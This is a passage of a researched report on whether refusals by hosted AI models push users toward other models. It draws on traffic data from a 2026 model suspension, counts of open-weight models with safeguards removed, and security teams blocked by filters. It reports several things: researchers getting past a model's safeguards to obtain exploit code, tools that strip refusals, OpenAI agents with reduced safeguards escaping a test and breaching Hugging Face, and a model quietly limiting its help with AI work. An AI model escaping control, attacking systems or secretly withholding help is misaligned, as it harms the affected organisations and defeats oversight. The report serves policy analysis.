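Even a precise substitution rate for ordinary users might not apply to misusers. Pasch cautions that arena users are self-selected and may not represent users in general. They probably represent criminals even less well. Many visitors come to compare models, so a refusal matters little to them. A fraudster who stands to make money from the answer has much more reason to persist. Criminals also have good reason to avoid a site that shares conversations with researchers.

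The votes may be a better guide to opportunistic misusers, since some people who ask arena models for something illicit on a whim could well be among them. But opportunistic misusers are also the most likely to give up when another answer isn't already on the screen, so their votes would overstate how much risk a refusal shifts elsewhere.

Satisfaction is probably irrelevant for sophisticated adversaries. Someone who needs working attack code will put up with a rude or clumsy model if it produces the code and keeps no records. They may expect the restricted model to refuse and go straight to an uncensored one, so a study that starts with a refusal would miss them.

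## Usage records from the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Traffic records can show where people take their work when they lose access to a model, whereas votes and surveys record what people think of a refusal. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Figures from three companies that handle AI requests or payments cover the weeks it was unavailable.

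### The shutdown and the release of GLM-5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on the afternoon of 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

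The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the behaviour that prompted the order carried almost no marginal risk.

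The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 had come back a few days earlier for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

During the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in stages, so sources disagree about the date. Zhipu gave the model to subscribers to its coding plan on 13 June and released the weights on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) counts from the subscriber launch, which puts the release one day after the shutdown began.

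The order can't have prompted Zhipu to build GLM-5.2. On 14 June the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* that some subscribers had started testing the model about two days earlier. The order could have moved the launch by a few days at most, though it certainly brought the launch more attention.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers and companies access to models from dozens of labs through a single connection. It measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) concedes that the company "isn't the whole market". Its data don't include chats with Claude in Anthropic's own app, for instance. Traffic from software agents overtook traffic from human users in February 2026. By November, agents sent 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests.

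*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on who gained from the suspension, uses OpenRouter's daily data to calculate each company's share of tokens in June.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change, first to last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 points |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +2.8 points |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.1 points |
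| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −0.7 points |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 points |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −3.0 points |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −3.2 points |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −6.8 points |
| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 | +8 trillion |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points between the launch week and the end of June, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%. According to the article, GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

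Both figures need correcting. The launch week was Anthropic's peak, and compared with the week before Fable 5 launched, its share fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Total traffic also grew by a third over the month, so Anthropic's models handled more tokens despite the smaller share, about 4.6 trillion in the first week of June and 5.6 trillion in the last.

The weekly shares seem to count only GLM-5.2, but the article's daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of traffic. With both models included, GLM's share rose from just under 2% to about 7% in two weeks, which is still a large gain.

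The daily figures also allow a better test of whether the shutdown caused that gain. From 13 to 15 June, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 hadn't yet reached OpenRouter. GLM-5.1's traffic should have risen on those days if Fable 5's users were turning to Zhipu, but it fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day. It then jumped to 231 billion on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 appeared on the platform, and to 345 billion the next day, before the new model took over.

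GLM's growth therefore began with its own launch, several days after the shutdown. The timing isn't conclusive, since two of those three quiet days fell on a weekend and Fable 5 users may have thought GLM-5.1 was too weak. Some could have been waiting for something better.

### Traffic and payments elsewhere

Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway, mostly for applications already in commercial use. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of tokens was 26% in April and 32% in May. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the share was again 32% in June, although Fable 5 was unavailable for more than half the month. It fell to 29.8% in July, after Fable 5 had returned. If the shutdown had driven many customers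 away from Anthropic, its share should have fallen in June.

Customers on the gateway had taken up Fable 5 quickly. In its first four days, they sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's overall share held steady, so much of that work probably went back to the Claude models they had been using the week before. A monthly average could hide a small dip in late June, though.

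Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that after Fable 5 returned, its daily volume went back to almost exactly the level before the shutdown, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. The original users may still have come back, because Fable 5 was available for only four days in June but for all of July. If 100 teams tried it in June and 1,000 used it in July, nine in ten would be new even if every original team had returned.

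A third set of records comes from Ramp, a company that manages business spending and tracks which AI services American firms pay for. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Only 5.8% of firms that spend money on AI used platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models, and 93.2% of that group also paid Anthropic.

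Payment data suggest that few firms left Anthropic altogether, but would miss a firm that moved half of its work to GLM-5.2 and kept its Claude subscription. The suspension may also have given firms little reason to leave. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July, when Fable 5 was available again, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic.

However, Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. Growth has since recovered. Anthropic could have lost revenue while keeping a steady share of tokens, because Fable 5 was its most expensive model and customers who fell back on Opus 4.8 would have paid less.

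### How much of the shift the shutdown caused

A rough calculation suggests that the shutdown could explain only part of GLM's growth. If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share until the end of June, its models would have handled about 1 trillion more tokens in the last week of the month. Even if all of those tokens had gone to GLM-5.2, they would make up less than half of the roughly 2.1 trillion it handled that week. With Anthropic's pre-launch share as the baseline, they would make up less than a quarter. These are net figures, so more usage could have moved from Claude to GLM if Anthropic was gaining customers from other companies at the same time.

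GLM-5.2 had a price advantage as well as good timing. Most providers charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, as Willison noted, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus. It used about as many tokens per task as Opus 4.8, so each task was cheaper too. A developer who switched in late June may have done so just to save money.

The move towards open-weight and Chinese models had also started earlier. In mid-September, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reported that Chinese models had been ahead of American ones for 20 consecutive weeks, so their lead began in late April. In the week before Fortune (2026) covered the shutdown on 16 June, the four most-used models on the platform were all Chinese. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models rose from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June and 36% in July.

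Other launches give some idea of how GLM-5.2 might have done without the shutdown. DeepSeek released two new models in May, when no major American model was suspended, and its share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in one month. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 was back online, and it ranked eighth on the gateway two weeks later. GLM-5.2 ranked eleventh about two weeks after its launch. The models differ in price and quality, so the comparison is loose, but GLM-5.2's rise looks fairly ordinary for a good open-weight model in 2026.

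A proper test would need records for individual accounts. Researchers could compare customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar customers who stayed on Opus 4.8. Both groups saw the same GLM-5.2 launch at the same price, but only the first group lost a model. If GLM use rose by 10 points in the first group and 7 in the second, the shutdown would account for roughly 3 points of the first group's increase.

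The two groups would need to have adopted earlier models at similar speeds, because people who try a new Claude model on its first day are also likely to try a new GLM model on its first day. OpenRouter and Vercel presumably have the data for this comparison. The order might have allowed a better one, between foreign users who lost access and Americans who kept it, if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart.

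The episode could also understate the effects of a longer restriction. Anthropic told customers that it was working to restore access as soon as possible, so many of them could reasonably wait. They'd had only four days to build anything that depended on Fable 5, and they could still use Anthropic's next-best model. The results would surely be different if a company's whole range of models were unavailable for a year.

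Some effects may also be slower. Shen reports that the shutdown led businesses around the world to reconsider their dependence on American technology. If a firm responded by adding a second supplier in September, the change wouldn't appear in June's figures, and in September's it would be hard to distinguish from the changes at firms that were adding cheap open-weight models anyway. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens by late November, up from 31% a year earlier.

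### Token traffic and misuse

Even a perfect measure of where the tokens went would show little about where the risk went, because tokens measure only how much text a model processes. A coding agent that rereads a large program hundreds of times uses a huge number of tokens, while a request for help with a cyberattack may use very few. In October, the average request from a human user on OpenRouter contained about 3,500 tokens. A million harmful requests of that size would have made up about 0.01% of the platform's traffic in the last week of June, so all of them could have moved from one company to another without changing any figure in the table above.

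Much misuse of Fable 5 was also unlikely, because its filters already sent most risky questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. The June suspension mainly affected people with ordinary work that Fable 5 did better, such as writing software, so where they went is weak evidence of where a blocked attacker would go.

People who used GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter were still under some supervision, because other companies host the model there and can cut a customer off. People who downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves had no such supervision, and they don't appear in any of these records. The files take up 1.51 terabytes, so few people could have done this at home, but a well-funded group could have. Some of the new use was clearly beneficial. GLM-5.2's users have included Hugging Face's security team, for example.

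### Bans by country and age

Two restrictions from 2025 would make better tests than the Fable 5 suspension, because they were meant to last and each applied to a defined group. In September, Anthropic extended its ban on use from China and some other countries to companies based elsewhere that are majority-owned by people or companies in those countries. In November, Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, closed open-ended chat to users under 18.

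None of the datasets above covers either change. Ramp tracks American businesses, and the published figures from OpenRouter and Vercel don't separate customers by ownership or age. Character.AI's users are also on a consumer app, so a service for developers wouldn't record their activity.

For Character.AI, adults could serve as the comparison group, since they kept their access. Researchers would need to track use of other companion apps before and after November 2025 and check whether it rose more among teenagers than among adults. They would also need to find out how many teenagers stayed on Character.AI by giving a false age, because those teenagers would appear to have stopped using companion apps while still facing the same risk.

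The same problem is harder to solve for Anthropic's ownership rule. A company can evade the rule by buying access through a reseller or a subsidiary that hides its owners. Its traffic would then stay with Anthropic under another name, but the rule would look completely successful in a count of known Chinese-owned customers.

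## Counts of open-weight models with safeguards removed

The traffic records don't cover people who run models themselves, so they probably miss most use of uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one uncensored model among the 529 models OpenRouter offered in October 2025. Researchers can still count uncensored models because many people who remove safeguards post the resulting models on Hugging Face.

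### The 10a Labs count

10a Labs, an AI security company, published the most recent count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific producers. This turned up 17,727 repositories, the pages from which people download model files. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

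The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. An original is a model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, by training it further or editing its weights. A copy is usually a compressed version that runs on an ordinary computer. Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown. These are counts of repositories, several of which can hold the same model.

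At least 1,055 accounts had published an original model, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, and three accounts produced 52% of all copies. One of the three takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page. Another converts models in bulk, and only 6% of its output is uncensored.

Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a free tool let them remove a model's safeguards with a single command. Over the next four and a half months, they averaged about 338 a month. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If its share was similar throughout the period, the other originals came to roughly 150 a month, still above the earlier 89, so the tool may not explain all of the growth. But many producers don't record their method, so some of those originals may also have come from the tool.

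### Why deleted models stay available

Deleting an original from Hugging Face doesn't remove its copies, because other people have posted them from their own accounts. Only 24% of producers also redistribute models. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged about two.

Copies also spread to other sites. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had reached at least one of five other platforms. Even if every site removed a model, people who had downloaded it would still have their copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, see no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing those copies.

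One of the three largest redistributors, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says copies of these models still exist elsewhere, but does not say how many.

Deletion may still be worthwhile. Bengio and colleagues consider removal by hosting sites a significant barrier for many casual misusers, although motivated ones can find another copy. Acting against a few redistributors would also affect more of the supply than pursuing a thousand producers. The effect might not last, since compression is largely automatic and someone else could take it over.

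### Applications and ease of deployment

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document processing tools each made up 16%. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

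New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new models. 10a Labs attributes it to the growth of a registry from which programmers can add a model to an application with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the registry, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because the registry offers it by default.

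This makes sense because a programmer needs only one uncensored model that works. The thousandth adds little unless it is more capable or easier to run, so the danger is probably growing more slowly than the number of models. The link to the registry is less certain because AI coding tools also made applications easier to write in 2025, and 10a Labs didn't compare its figures with the growth of ordinary AI applications.

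Published code doesn't show whether anyone used it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of roughly seven each. Stars are public bookmarks, so a criminal might well avoid leaving one, but most of these projects don't seem to have much of a following. Some services elsewhere have larger followings. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models, including one that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

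### How modified models answer unsafe prompts

Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to September 2025. This count also relied on keywords, including "roleplay", which could have brought in some models that still refuse harmful requests. The total includes copies, so it is more comparable to 10a Labs' combined total of 11,635 than to its 3,471 originals.

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 models by a different method. They started with 1,218 known examples and traced which other models shared their ancestry or training data. All 84 models they checked at random were uncensored. However, their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any. One of these is the most downloaded model on their list, an ordinary release from the French company Mistral with 19 million downloads.

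To test whether modified models behave as advertised, Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgements of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of 300 sampled answers. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. For one group of requests, which included writing phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

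Size made little difference to compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. But the test measured whether a model complied, not how well it answered, so wrong or partial answers counted as compliance. The 20 models tested were also among the larger and newer ones in their families, while the most common size in the full collection was about 8 billion parameters.

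If a model never learned something dangerous, removing its refusals won't supply the missing knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering harmful material out of the training data resisted tampering ten times as well as defences added after training. Developers who filter can therefore limit what people gain by switching to an uncensored version, though filtering may also leave the model without some useful abilities.

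### Known uses

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, gives some examples of actual use. Several people on X said they had generated pornography. Someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool that removes them.

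The forum exchange is the closest of these to displacement, since the user wanted to get past a restriction and learned of another way to do it. It doesn't show whether they used it or whether anyone lost money. The claim about explosives comes from an anonymous person with reasons to boast. Modified models also have legitimate users, including security researchers, and police may use the models to simulate terrorist attacks.

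The report also suggests that switching to a modified model could make a person more dangerous. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, worries less about the information these models provide than about their encouragement. Some respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, which might push an isolated person further. If so, a user who switches could do more harm than if a hosted model had simply answered the question.

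SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes an attempt to observe use directly. A 293-day scan, run with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running open models. Only 201 of them, or about 0.1%, used prompt templates that remove safeguards, according to The Hacker News (2026). This surely undercounts uncensored models, because a model with altered weights doesn't need a special template. The scan also couldn't detect models on private computers, where a careful criminal would run one.

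### Supply without a record of demand

Someone who downloads an uncensored model may have just had a request refused by ChatGPT, or may be a novelist or hobbyist who never asked a hosted model. Arena voters dislike refusals, which makes the first case plausible, but nobody knows how common it is.

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of models with safeguards removed, but this doesn't show how many people use them. Hugging Face doesn't publish figures per user, and a rented server may download the same model every time it starts. The collection had slightly more downloads than one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million.

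The timing of growth suggests that people modify models mostly because new ones come out or the work gets easier, rather than because of restrictions. In Sokhansanj's data, uncensored models multiplied after the release of major open-weight families such as Llama 2 and Qwen2, and growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable models came out. In 10a Labs' data, the surge followed the new tool.

Restrictions seem to motivate some producers. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". There is also commercial demand, as one company commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it alongside mainstream models such as Gemini. If that company keeps suitable records, it could measure how often customers resubmit a prompt to the uncensored model after a mainstream model refuses it. This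 would give a substitution rate for at least one service.

Researchers could also check whether downloads of uncensored models change when a developer tightens or loosens the rules on a hosted model. Anthropic's loosening of its biology filters in August 2026 would have been a useful test. Hugging Face shows only the past month's downloads and the all-time total, so someone has to record the figures every month.

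### Gomes's displacement argument

Gomes expects people who lose access to open-weight models to turn to informal channels, illicit suppliers or providers outside Western regulation, all of which are harder to see and govern. The paper offers four main indicators:

- Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.
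- Free programs let people run compressed models on their own computers.
- In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

The smuggling evaded a restriction on chips rather than on models. It also doesn't show that the export controls failed overall, because more chips might have reached the same buyers without the controls. The two million models include everything on the site, and Sokhansanj's uncensored models are less than half a percent of them. Programs for running models locally make displacement possible, but people also use them for privacy or to save money.

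The Gartner result fits the argument least well. When an employee secretly uses a public chatbot, the employer can't supervise that use, but the chatbot's developer can still filter the requests and close the account. This is a serious problem for the company's confidential data, though the public chatbot may have better safeguards against misuse such as fraud or weapons research than the approved service.

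None of the four indicators tracks users after a developer restricts a model. Gomes's claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but objects to restriction without a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. Even with such an alternative, Gomes expects people who want to avoid oversight to leave, and they include the people it is most important for safeguards to stop.

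### The concern that open weights widen misuse

The counts of uncensored models also pose a problem for Gomes's argument. Every model in 10a Labs' collection descends from one that a developer chose to release. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models account for 84% of those with a known Western origin, and Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of those with a known Chinese one. If these companies had kept their weights private, the producers of uncensored models would have had far fewer models to modify.

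Bengio and colleagues accept that open weights help researchers and poorer countries, as Gomes stresses, but they warn that releasing them lets more people misuse AI without oversight. A developer can't make anyone install a fix. Bengio and colleagues add that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. The 8,164 repackaged copies weaken that point, because these users can download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

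The clearest evidence of harm concerns image models, but all these counts cover only language models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their finding doesn't show how many offenders first tried a hosted service.

Gomes, and Bengio and colleagues, could both be right about the same case. Suppose a hosted model refuses to help a fraudster, who then downloads an uncensored model and uses it to commit the fraud. Gomes would expect the fraudster to switch models after the refusal, and Bengio and colleagues would point out that open weights made the switch possible. If the fraudster had had no other way to get help, he or she might have given up, and the refusal would have prevented the fraud.

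The disagreement is therefore largely about what to do next. Withdrawing Llama now would achieve little, because thousands of copies exist. Developers can still choose whether to release stronger models. Bengio and colleagues warn against judging each release only by its marginal risk, because a series of models may add a great deal to what is already available even if each one adds little.

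## Case reports from security teams refused by commercial models

A few security teams have published accounts of being refused by a hosted model and then finishing the job on an open-weight one. These accounts show why the teams switched, whereas counts of uncensored models show only how many substitutes exist. The teams were protecting their own systems, so the refusals blocked legitimate work. These teams are real examples of the delayed defenders in Commey's model.

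### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that, to work out what the agent had done, staff first sent the logs to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to the company, these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

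The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released a month earlier, and ran it on the company's own hardware. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs on the company's systems.

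The disclosure doesn't compare GLM-5.2 with the models that refused, or report how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals. The company was also unusually well placed to switch, since its business is hosting open models and it had the hardware to run a large one. In a comment on the disclosure, a reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for victims with fewer processors.

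At first, Hugging Face didn't know which model the attacker had used. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack came from two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and ran them without the filters it uses on its public services.

Some commentators took the incident as proof that safeguards favour attackers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who argues that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models. That may be true in general, but this attacker hadn't jailbroken a hosted model or downloaded an open one. The incident shows that safeguards hindered a defender, but not whether they would have stopped an outside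 attacker, because OpenAI had turned its safeguards off.

Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### A refused code review

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) describes a less urgent case. His team wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent it had released the week before. It tried two commercial coding tools, Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out possible lines of attack, then refused to continue, and Claude Code tried to hand the job to a weaker model. The team completed the review by running GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in OpenWorker itself.

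Refusing to help people find flaws in their own code may have a security benefit in this case, though Ng can't think of any. OpenWorker is open source, so anyone can download the code and ask a model to find its flaws, and a stranger's request would look just like the owner's. A refusal slows the stranger down too. The delay may be small, since the stranger can also use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which Ng found good enough. However, Ng doesn't report what the review found, so it is hard to know how much worse they were than Fable 5 would have been.

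Ng and Hugging Face both have an interest in promoting open models, but I see no reason to doubt either account on that basis. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models when the two companies made contact.

### Complaints about Fable 5

Security professionals had been complaining about Fable 5 since its launch in June. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade publication CSO that routine incident response, detection and forensic tasks went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A practitioner quoted in SecurityBrief contrasted Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate" with tests in which legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often.

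These two figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure was the share of all sessions in which a request went to the weaker model, and most sessions don't involve security. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the filters interrupted every one of them, Anthropic's figure could still be below 5%.

AI researchers had a different complaint. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 at first limited its help with some work on building AI models without telling the user. Anthropic changed this within days. Hidden limits affect substitution differently from refusals, because people who don't know they are getting worse help have no reason to look for an alternative.

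The filters also blocked harmless science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted blocked questions as failures, which means the filters blocked more than a third of the questions. This is one of the few published indications of how often the filters were wrong, but it covers exam questions rather than security work.

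### Why the filters catch defenders

The developers admit that their models sometimes refuse legitimate security teams. Defensive and offensive requests often look alike, and according to the Reuters story, attackers in recent breaches tricked models by posing as legitimate defenders. A filter that trusted everyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would be easy to fool.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In the Fable 5 launch announcement, it conceded that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Anthropic's help page for the later Claude Opus 5 says its filters check everything the model reads, including files, so text that the user didn't type can trigger them. Filters like these would flag a log full of attack commands even if the question about it were harmless. Hugging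 Face was probably blocked for this reason, but it didn't name the providers, so this isn't certain.

SC Media reports that in Anthropic's tests without evasion attempts, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive hacking tasks. This is encouraging evidence that the safeguards would stop opportunistic misusers, but much weaker evidence that they would stop sophisticated adversaries.

Government pressure made the filters stricter. During the June suspension, Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, warned that any fix would make Fable 5 less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a filter that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Ng's team ran into the safeguards after this change.

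In September, Anthropic began letting all users of Claude Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, so Ng's request would probably go through now. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes the company as promising Claude Code users "around 60% fewer interventions per session". The two figures measure different things, since interventions include correct blocks. Without the original rate, neither figure shows how many defenders the filters still interrupt.

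### Verification programmes for security users

Both companies now try to solve the problem by checking who is asking. OpenAI announced its programme in February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By June, the terms in *Trusted Access for Cyber* covered malware analysis and other defensive work, so this route existed before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the incident. Neither company has said whether Hugging Face had applied earlier.

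OpenAI's programme is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products, and has two tiers. Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
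| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attack tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Organisations and individuals | Not stated |
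| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced attack tests, vulnerability research | Organisations | Not stated |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a paid plan and government photo ID. Organisations must prove their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls, and the requirements rise with each tier. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. It may also turn down organisations because of their legal environment or customers, and says it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

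For individual access, OpenAI requires a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key. The programme isn't available in every region, and support staff can't overturn a rejection.

Anthropic's fastest target for approval is too slow for a team that applies during an attack. Hugging Face, for example, finished its analysis in hours. Approval can come sooner than the target, and a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon, but one case doesn't show that teams can rely on this. A security firm that works for clients needs a further approval from Anthropic, which takes about a week. The outside forensic specialists Hugging Face brought in would have needed this second approval to use Claude on the case.

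Anthropic has said it expects to reject some eligible applicants to its Cyber Verification Program by mistake, and to block some legitimate work even by approved users. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a notice sent to one successful applicant, lists work that is still prohibited, including building systems to control hacked machines. Hugging Face's logs contained traces of such a system, so an approved account might also have been refused unless the filters could distinguish studying one from building one.

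OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives completion rates from an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing exploits and getting past login checks:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older specialised model: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Blue made almost no difference on this test, but it isn't meant for this kind of work. OpenAI hasn't published how often Blue users get an answer when they ask for help with an incident, which would be more useful for understanding a case like Hugging Face's. In late November, OpenAI also kept standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for Blue users. An individual defender can pass verification and still have to choose between an older model and a newer one with standard safeguards.

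Approved users can also lose access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, an approved user reports losing it overnight in August. OpenAI has apologised for removing some individuals' access after an error in its verification process, though this may not be what happened to that user. OpenAI may also suspend access temporarily if an account's traffic looks suspicious, which could affect someone uploading attack logs.

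Verification creates its own risk, because an impostor who passes gets a model with fewer safeguards. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. Still, the developer can close the impostor's account.

### Defenders and attackers nobody has counted

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no figures for ordinary defensive work. The published cases prove that a refusal can send a legitimate user to an open-weight model, and they show that the switch depended on an urgent task, a good enough substitute and people able to run it. They can't supply the missing figures, because teams had less to report if they gave up or accepted a weaker model, and nothing to report if they got an answer on the first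 try.

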